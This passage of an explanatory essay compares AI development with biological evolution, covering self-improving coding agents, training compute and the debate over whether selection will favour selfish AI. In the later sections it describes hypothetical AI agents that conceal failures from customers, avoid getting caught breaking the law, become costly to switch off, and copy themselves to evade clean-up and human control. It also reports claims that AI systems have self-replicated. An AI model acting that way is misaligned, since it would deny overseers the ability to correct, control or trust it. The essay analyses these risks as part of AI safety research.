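| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The difference between the two Polyglot results shows why scores on the tasks used for selection can exaggerate progress. With only 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score of about 38 per cent up or down by 7 points. An experimenter who picks the highest scorer from many agents will therefore tend to pick a lucky one. The last two rows are better evidence of a general improvement, because they show agents' scores on a benchmark that was not used to evolve them. The improvement carried over well from SWE-bench to Polyglot but only slightly in the other direction.

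The gains came from better tools and working methods. For example, the agents evolved a way to edit a few lines of a file without replacing the whole file, and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and used a lot of expensive computing. The best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had checked, but not as well as the best private ones.

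Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving code as well as at solving the test problems. Progress was also worse when the system kept only the latest working version, because one bad change then held back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so, as in Avida, a drop in performance sometimes came before a larger gain.

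Later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to biological fitness, which also concerns later generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved at tasks in several fields.

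### What earns a program more copies

In these experiments, programs became more capable when greater ability led to more copies and could be reached through a series of useful steps, with an occasional step backwards. When selection favoured faster copying, as in Tierra, programs often became smaller. The Darwin Gödel Machine hardly penalises size. It chooses parents by their scores and number of offspring, so an agent can become longer and slower without reducing its chance of being chosen, unless it runs out of time. By contrast, evolution favours a larger brain in an animal only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

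The choice of reward can also produce results the experimenter did not want. When the Polyworld researchers selected agents for neural complexity itself, complexity rose to about 0.9, roughly three times the usual level, but the agents mostly spun in place. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent selected only for benchmark scores could become less safe in ways the benchmark does not measure. They kept their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

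People also control the copying in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so these systems do not show what would happen if AI agents copied themselves freely outside a laboratory. Neither system's selection produced the language model that writes the changes. The model's abilities come mainly from gradient descent, a training method that adjusts all of a neural network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error.

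## How training an AI system differs from biological evolution

Gradient descent works so differently from natural selection that the history of life may be a poor guide to AI. People have still used that history to predict both that engineers can build human-level AI and that AI will improve suddenly as it approaches human level. The case for the second prediction is much weaker, because it depends on details of human evolution that AI development may not share.

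### Whether engineers can do what evolution did

Moravec compared intelligence with flight to support the argument that engineers can probably do what evolution did. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he wrote that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it".

Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument has two versions. Engineers might rerun evolution on computers, or they might conclude from evolution's success that producing intelligence isn't extremely hard and then do it in their own way. Aircraft designers took the second approach when they learned from birds that something heavier than air can fly and then designed their own machines to do it.

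The fact that evolution produced intelligence does not by itself show that engineers can, because engineers might be worse than evolution at finding designs that work. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about engineers needs separate evidence, and that enough of this evidence would make the argument from evolution unnecessary. Engineers have since built systems that write working software, so the argument matters less now than it did in 2012.

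The argument also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Our own existence cannot show this because of the observation selection effect, but two kinds of evidence avoid that problem. The first is that intelligence evolved separately in octopuses and crows, which suggests that brains like theirs were not extraordinarily hard to evolve once nerve cells existed.

The other is timing. In Carter's model, a hard step is about equally likely to occur at any time during the available period. Suppose six hard steps led to humans over four billion years, and the last one occurred in our recent ancestors. The chance that at least one of the other five occurred in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees is about 5 × 6/4,000, or 0.75 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

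Luck could still have played a large part elsewhere. A crow's brain may work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human level, just as programmers cannot easily adapt a chess program to other tasks. But some kinds of luck have no bearing on AI. If intelligence is rare because few planets have a suitable climate, that does not make AI harder to build. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should make us more confident, though not certain, that human-level AI is feasible.

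Shulman and Bostrom were doubtful about rerunning evolution on a computer. They assumed that about 10^25 nerve cells were alive at any time, and estimated that simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail the simulation needs. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Engineers could leave out much of what evolution did, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would cut the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

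### The information in a single trial

Gradient descent needs far less computation than a rerun of evolution, partly because it extracts more information from each trial. In natural selection, an animal's whole life produces one result, the number of offspring it leaves. That number depends on thousands of genes as well as luck, so it doesn't show which genes helped. In gradient descent, the network makes a prediction, and the training program works backwards through the network from the error. For every parameter, it calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error, and by how much.

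Together, these corrections make up the gradient. In a network with a billion parameters, the gradient is the direction in a billion-dimensional space along which the error changes fastest. An engineer who couldn't calculate it could estimate it by repeatedly changing all the parameters slightly at random and measuring each change's effect on the error. The engineer would then average the changes, giving more weight to those with larger effects and reversing those that increased the error.

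The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how good the estimate is. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With n trials and d parameters, the cosine is roughly:

√(n / (n + d))

For 1,000 trials and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.001. A small step in the estimated direction therefore reduces the error by about a thousandth as much as an equally long step in the best direction. Calculating the true gradient takes about as much computation as three trials, so the 1,000 trials use more than 300 times as much computation for a thousandth of the improvement. The engineer would need about 333 million trials to reach a cosine of 0.5.

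This example exaggerates evolution's disadvantage. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, much of which has little to do with the brain. Sexual reproduction lets a population test many mutations at once and combine the useful ones. Selection can also do some things that gradient descent can't. A mutation can duplicate a gene or add a new part, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the parameters that engineers have provided. Gradient descent also needs small changes in a parameter to have small effects. Changing one symbol in a computer program often breaks the program, which is why AlphaEvolve improves programs by selection.

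How much gradient descent gains from a trial also depends on the task. A language model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every word. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, a model may work for an hour and then receive a single score. The training program still calculates a correction for every parameter, but the corrections are less reliable because the score doesn't show which of the model's steps helped. This kind of training resembles natural selection more closely than learning to predict text does.

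Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, included this delay in an estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her formula was:

training operations = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience it needs for one useful piece of feedback, and D is the number of pieces of feedback it needs. Her median estimate with the methods of 2020 is 10^31 operations if H is typically about half a minute, and 10^38 if H is about a year.

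### Evolution's computation and AI training

Cotra also estimated how much computation all animal brains have performed since the first nerve cells. She put the time at about 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals alive at any moment she used 10^21, based on nematode worms, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

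As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Evolution therefore used about 200 trillion (2 × 10^14) times as much computation. The table adds Cotra's other estimates.

| Process | Operations | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
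| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Training transformative AI, with feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20,000 times |
| The same, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million times |
| The same, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 200 billion times |
| All animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |

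Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so estimates for AI training are uncertain. For one of Anthropic's models, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, inferred from a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Grok 4 already had the largest known training run in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an undisclosed run has probably exceeded Grok 4's. Even if a run were ten times as large as Grok 4's, the estimate for evolution would still be 20 trillion times larger.

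The figure for evolution is much less certain. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that using as much computation as evolution did would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but disputes how Cotra estimated the amount. Her figure counts only the computation done by animals' brains. A computer would also have to simulate the world those animals learned in, which could take more computation than the brains. Shulman and Bostrom considered this problem in 2012. They accepted that simulating nature down to its smallest particles would be hopeless, but thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

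*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft that Ahuja and Schmidt describe as unpolished, estimates an upper bound on the figure from the energy that Earth gets from the Sun. Converting this energy into operations at the efficiency of a human brain gives a maximum of 6 × 10^40, while using the efficiency of the whole human body gives 2 × 10^40. Both results are close to Cotra's estimate, but they depend on how many operations a brain performs, which nobody knows well.

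If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, it would take about 20 years to get from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41. Growth that fast is very unlikely to last that long, so if AI needed as much computation as evolution, it would be a long way off. But Cotra gave only about a 10 per cent chance that training transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than this hypothesis predicts.

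### Wasteful evolution or a head start from human text

Today's AI systems can do much of what people do, though training them took far less computation than evolution used. One explanation is that evolution was very wasteful. It was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other traits, such as those that matter in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom add that lethal mutations keep recurring, and that evolution has no way to use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer would avoid both kinds of waste.

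Most of Cotra's total also comes from very small brains. If ten million hominins had been alive throughout the six million years since our split from chimpanzees, each with a brain performing 10^15 operations a second, they would have performed about 2 × 10^36 operations in total. The true number must be lower, because populations and brains were smaller for most of that time. Even this overestimate is one fifty-thousandth of Cotra's 10^41.

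The other explanation is that language models start from the results of evolution and culture. They learn from text by people whose brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years and whose knowledge took thousands of years to accumulate. A model can learn from a proof without repeating the centuries of work that led to it. On this view, much of evolution's computation was necessary, but AI companies benefit from it without having to repeat it.

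Both explanations are probably partly right, but they imply different things about future AI progress. If training takes so little computation mainly because evolution was wasteful, AI systems could go well beyond human knowledge with moderate amounts of computation. If the main reason is that systems learn from human text, progress should become harder once they have to discover things nobody has written down.

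AI systems do not always need human examples to learn. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. But people wrote those rules, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly, which it cannot do with drug trials.

The comparison with evolution also assumes that training produces the equivalent of a brain, but people learn from much less data than AI systems do. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. A baby's brain needs only about 10^24 operations to develop into a competent adult's, because evolution has already found a design that learns efficiently. Engineers have not yet matched that efficiency, so part of the gap between evolution and AI training may reflect something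 AI still lacks.

In 2020 Cotra doubted that a brain's 10^24 operations were the right guide to AI training, partly because companies could already afford that many and had not built transformative AI. If they were the right guide, she thought engineers would probably need about 1,000 times as many, or 10^27, which is only twice the number used to train Grok 4. Developers were far from testing this possibility when she wrote, but they are now close.

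### Limits on brains and limits on AI

Several things that may have limited human intelligence do not apply to AI. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and for most of human history a mother had to find enough food to support the growth of her child's brain. Human generations last more than 20 years, and every child has to learn to speak and count from the beginning. Engineers can enlarge a neural network without these problems, and they can copy a trained network with everything it has learned.

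Further brain growth may also have stopped benefiting humans because they could rely on one another's skills, as in González-Forero and Gardner's model. A company does not have this reason to stop improving its AI system. The size at which human brains stopped growing is therefore weak evidence of a limit on how intelligent a machine can be.

Some of AI's limits resemble the biological ones. Data centres need electricity as brains need food, and the supply of chips limits how large a model companies can train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, counting research, training and answering users. Taking over all the rest would have given it 7 to 10 times as much. If its use grew fivefold a year, it would reach that limit in 14 to 17 months. After that, growth would depend on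 how fast manufacturers could build new chips, unless engineers learned to do more with the chips they had.

Running a model also costs money every time somebody uses it, much as an animal has to feed its brain every day. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^12 operations for each word it writes, and its average answer is 1,000 words long. Each answer then takes 2 × 10^15 operations. At a billion answers a day, the answers would take 250 days to use as much computation as a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

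A model twice as large needs about twice as much computation for every answer, so a company may prefer a smaller one that is nearly as good. Engineers can reduce the computation by building networks that use only some of their parameters for each word, but the basic trade-off between ability and upkeep is the same as in the earlier fruit example.

Data may be another limit. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, expects that AI systems will struggle to master a new field without data from that field, just as scientists can take a theory only so far without new experiments. An AI system may think much faster than a biologist, but it would still have to wait for the cells in an experiment to grow.

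### The step from ape to human

Animals have had nerve cells for about 600 million years, and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees in roughly the last 1 per cent of that time. Humans have roughly three times as many brain cells as chimpanzees, but have built cities and gone to the Moon, while the tools chimpanzees use are as simple as sticks for catching termites. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains*, in the debate in Hanson and colleagues, is based on this contrast. If a modest change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a modest improvement to an AI system might also suddenly make it much more capable.

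Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, has made a related prediction that he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will quickly extend to many new fields, while the methods that made it behave well stop working. Evidence that abilities can extend this quickly does not show that safety methods would fail at the same time.

If extra brain cells alone explained the difference between apes and humans, AI might go through a similar change quite quickly. A common rule of thumb is that the number of parameters in a network should grow with the square root of the computation used to train it. If that computation grew fivefold a year, networks would triple in size about every 16 months. That would be much faster than evolution, but developers would still have time to test intermediate models. A jump within days or weeks would need some other cause.

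The main objection, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it is not surprising that most animals never came close to developing either. Suppose a carmaker spends 50 years improving comfort and then starts to care about speed. Its cars' top speed may barely change for 50 years and then rise rapidly, even if every improvement is small. If the company had cared about speed from the beginning, the increase would have been more gradual. AI developers have tried to make their systems useful at every stage, so the systems' abilities should rise more steadily than animals' abilities did through evolution.

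Püschel and colleagues found that hominin brains grew gradually, which fits part of this explanation. The greatest changes in human power came much later. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that brains have grown since. Modern technology was therefore not the result of a sudden increase in brain size.

However, developers don't necessarily aim at the abilities that would matter most. They can train a model to predict text or pass tests, and hope it also becomes good at original research. If research depends on several abilities that are of little use separately, like learning and memory in Gavrilets and Vose's model, progress could look slow until the last one is in place. Christiano's objection is strongest where developers can reward partial success, as the Avida experimenters did.

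Yudkowsky has also argued that hominin brains kept growing because more intelligence continued to bring large rewards. The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found is compatible with this. But average selection for larger brains was extremely weak, as calculated earlier, and the reward was more surviving offspring. We can infer little from that about how much more science an AI system could do if it were slightly more intelligent.

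Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. If a brain updates what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the genes once. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, and a brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, as Pope assumes, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Human abilities therefore increased enormously once people could preserve and build on what others had learned, even though individual brains had improved only gradually.

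Pope argues that AI training has no similar store of wasted learning to release. Developers don't train billions of short-lived systems, delete what they learned and then slightly adjust the design. They put most of the computation into one large model, whose parameters keep what it learns. They do train each new model largely from scratch, which wastes the computation spent on older ones. But if every run is five times as large as the one before, all the previous runs together add up to only a quarter of the latest:

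1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

Even if developers could reuse all of that earlier work perfectly, they would gain the equivalent of 25 per cent more computation, which is tiny compared with the gain Pope attributes to culture.

Pope's account explains why human progress sped up, but not why this happened only in humans. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs, but none has learned to read a textbook. Something about human brains makes cumulative culture possible, and a fairly small genetic change may have been enough to produce it. Language models already learn from human culture, so they won't make the same jump by starting to learn from it. But our ancestors also created that culture without anyone to teach them. An AI system that could reliably make its own discoveries and build on them might improve rapidly in a way it couldn't by reading human text.

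Many deployed models also lose what they learn in one task before they start the next, which is a little like an animal's learning disappearing when it dies. Solving this problem might improve models rapidly. But companies can already save records of what their models did and train later models on them, so there is probably much less lost learning to recover than there was for our ancestors.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objects to comparing AI training with evolution. He thinks training is more like one brain learning during its lifetime, and that evolution corresponds to researchers designing the learning method. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, but this doesn't show how long researchers will need to find a good learning method or how suddenly they will find it.

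This comparison does not rule out a jump either. If researchers discovered a method that learned as efficiently as a human brain, a training run the size of Grok 4's would give it as much computation as 500 human brains perform from birth to age 32. AI could then improve greatly without any increase in computing power. That depends on whether such a method exists and how easy it is to find, which the history of apes and humans cannot show.

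Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly. AI systems might speed up the research that improves them, or collect new training data faster than human scientists could. He expects these processes to cause a less abrupt change than human culture did, because they would not suddenly start using learning that had previously been lost. He also thinks they are easier to prepare for, since researchers can already test whether a new training method weakens existing safety methods. He sees a greater risk in systems that choose their own training data, because repeated rounds of training could gradually change their values.

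## Whether competition among AI systems is natural selection

Once developers have trained an AI system, they and their customers decide whether to copy, adapt or replace it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that these decisions amount to natural selection and will tend to favour AI systems that act against human interests. His main critics accept that the minimal conditions for selection hold, but dispute who controls the selection and which traits it favours.

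### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

The argument starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary, because an army and an advertising agency want different things from them. They also resemble earlier systems, because developers often make new versions by modifying old ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems spread further than others, because more people adopt them and rivals imitate them.

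Hendrycks compares this with the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost users as it became incompatible with newer websites, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competitor's product.

He also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes and makes no reference to genes:

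Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a system's score for the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if systems with high scores leave more successors. The second term is the average of Δz, the difference in score between a system and its successors, weighted by number of successors.

Suppose half of the AI systems in use score 2 for willingness to cut corners and half score 4. Companies deploy 0.8 successors for each system that scores 2 and 1.2 for each that scores 4. If successors are identical to their predecessors, the average rises from 3 to 3.2. If developers instead retrain each successor to score 0.5 lower than its predecessor, the average falls to 2.7. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so meeting them does not determine whether AI systems will become more willing to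 cut corners.

Hendrycks's next premise is that competition weakens human control over the outcome. In his scenario, a company that gives work to an AI system checks the results carefully at first. After months without a mistake, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same fall behind.

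Hendrycks cites the move away from programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, as evidence that competition already has this effect. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks such as AlphaZero perform better, but it is much harder to see how they reach their decisions. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they have selected systems that resist control.

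The last premise is that selection favours selfish traits. Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and more, so it will sometimes make more money. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while a company's daily work has come to depend so much on another that switching it off would be expensive. The company is more likely to keep the second.

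Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. This definition is broad enough to cover even a program that does a job well and leaves a worker unemployed, so evidence of selfishness in this sense is not necessarily evidence that AI systems will deceive people or seize power.

Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals may help others that can return the favour, and people may eventually have little to offer a much more capable AI system. Animals also help their relatives. According to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours such help when

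r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is 0.5. Between a person and an AI system it is practically zero, so the condition is never met. Between two identical copies of a model it would be 1, and selection would favour help whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. If AI systems evolved in this way, they would be more likely to cooperate with one another than with us.

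### What a model would have to include

The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, as biologists and economists routinely do. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that people can use contracts to influence what AI systems do.

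A simple model shows that the first assumption could favour either honest or dishonest systems. Suppose two AI assistants each fail at 10 tasks in 100. The first reports all its failures, while the second hides nine of its 10. Customers who judge by the failures they see will count 10 for the first assistant and one for the second, so they will choose the second.

Now suppose that customers later discover a fraction d of the hidden failures, and treat each of these as k times as bad as a failure the assistant had reported. The dishonest assistant's total is then 1 + 9dk, and the honest one does better if:

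1 + 9dk > 10, or dk > 1

If customers discover a quarter of the hidden failures, they must treat each one as more than four times as bad for selection to favour honesty. Inspections raise the share discovered (d), and fines or liability raise how heavily each one counts (k). AI systems may well evolve to please us, as Cowen expects, but whether this makes them trustworthy depends on how many of their hidden failures we can discover.

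Cowen's second assumption comes from the economics of employment. An employer who can't watch a worker all the time can tie pay to results. Marginal Revolution suggests that this could work very well with AI systems that care only about their average reward. Systems that dislike risk would do less than we wanted, but still a fair amount. If they did nothing useful, people would stop investing in them. But this kind of contract works only if the AI system values something we can give it or withhold, and a system that could take what it wanted wouldn't need a contract.

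Researchers have since begun to build formal models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes: selection among existing AI models or agents, learned improvements that later models inherit, and agents' decisions about how much effort to spend searching for improvements. Only the first corresponds to ordinary Darwinian evolution.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this shows very little. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects.

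| Feature | Typical animal evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Deliberate changes by designers, often large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | No foresight | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

In their view, the most important difference is that people do the selecting. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself.

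Selection without foresight often produces selfish animals, because those that look after themselves have more offspring. Breeders, by contrast, have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo selection. But his conclusion about selfishness is plausible only under the narrow meaning, which excludes breeding.

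A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would still call such systems domesticated, because people would choose which ones to copy.

Hendrycks rejects the distinction in an appendix. He argues that a manager who must choose the most competitive AI system or go bankrupt is hardly free to choose, so nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection. He adds that anyone who expects selection to be weak must show that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different systems and that they will face little competition. This is a reasonable reply to that view, but Boudry and Friederich's main objection is about the direction of selection, since strong competition to be obedient would produce very obedient systems.

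Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can favour safety, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer as they developed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

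The airline example is strongest where the customer suffers the harm. Passengers have a reason to avoid an airline whose planes crash. But if an AI system makes money for its owner by deceiving other people, the owner has no such reason to replace it, so regulators or courts would have to provide one.

Deception is a further difficulty, because an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. For selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it. But the model of the two assistants doesn't require a selfish system to start with. If systems differ, for whatever reason, in how many failures they conceal, customers can spread concealment because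 they cannot see it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems go feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed without human control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computers and money, the two philosophers would expect selection to favour selfishness, which would put people in grave danger.

Domestication can fail in this way even though it often makes animals and plants less fit for life in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such escapes, concludes that domestication is not always a one-way process.

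### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warn about AI systems whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. These scenarios correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, respectively.

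Müller and colleagues conclude from decades of experiments such as Tierra that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. They also think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of that system's agents reproduce. This is a good objection to calling the system an ecosystem, but it is less clear how long it will hold, because later systems can also change how they modify themselves.

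Müller and colleagues doubt that the history of domestication is reassuring about AI. Farmers selected for traits such as more milk or bigger ears of corn, which did not affect the farmers' ability to control how their animals and crops reproduced. AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species.

Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He is right that greater ability does not by itself create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to evade control, so better evidence would have to come from agents like that.

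The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues say that because so many people copy and select these models, the process looks more like ecology than farming. Even if a company selects for obedience, users may later select for the ability to hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry compares this to traditional farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs to suit their own preferences. Because AI users also want different things, he thinks AI systems are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. But if a lineage that can copy itself is dangerous, one careless or malicious user may be enough to start it, even if everyone else's preferences vary.

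### Why imperfect control could backfire

Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the April paper from Szathmáry's institute. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics for the same reason.

Suppose a million copies of an AI system are spreading without permission, and one in 10,000 starts with a variation. Each time a clean-up program runs, it deletes half of the copies with the variation and 99 per cent of the rest. Between clean-ups, both types multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again.

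| Clean-ups so far | Share of copies with the resistant variation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93% |

Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50. The first two seem to work well, but by the fourth nearly half of all copies survive. A clean-up that deleted every copy would leave nothing to evolve, which is why the April paper calls for complete human control of AI reproduction.

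Resistance can evolve only if copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit, but computers normally copy files exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with inherited variation, and so undergo Darwinian evolution. However, the replicators depended on their environment to run and train them, much as a virus depends on a cell. Lineages could also start copying themselves perfectly, after which they stopped evolving.

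AI systems might also acquire useful traits without mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. The April paper suggests that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them and add it to its own. A lineage could then change even if copying were perfect, although Boudry and Friederich would point out that changes made with foresight are not blind evolution.

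### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered the April paper in his *Brooms* essay and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He then published a shorter comment in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed there that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but thought the three researchers had overstated how close it was.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare failures. For example, if a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence range). At ten million uses a day, that rate would mean about 10,000 failures a day.

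Boudry acknowledges this risk in *What Does AI Want?* but says all breeding carried it until recently, since farmers selected animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because a farmer who misjudges a bull ends up with one bad animal and perhaps some bad calves, while a company may already have deployed a misjudged AI system to millions of people.

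Müller and colleagues also say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction, and have broken into other computers and copied themselves there. They cite a preprint for each claim, and accept that neither ability evolved. Self-copying makes the ecosystem scenario possible, but selection also needs inherited differences and enough surviving copies to continue for many generations.

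The researchers invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that delaying a technology can also do harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most immediate policy question.

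They disagree more about what would happen after an escape. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that eliminating them all would be very hard. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. Müller and colleagues think an escape could cause human society to collapse.

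On 10 July PNAS published a letter that tried to make the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios more useful to regulators. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers to assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
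- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting its own code;
- what determines which variants continue, such as test scores or sales;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would also make developers of high-impact agents keep records of each system's ancestry. A developer could not release a system that could rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and would have to show beforehand that people could shut it down.

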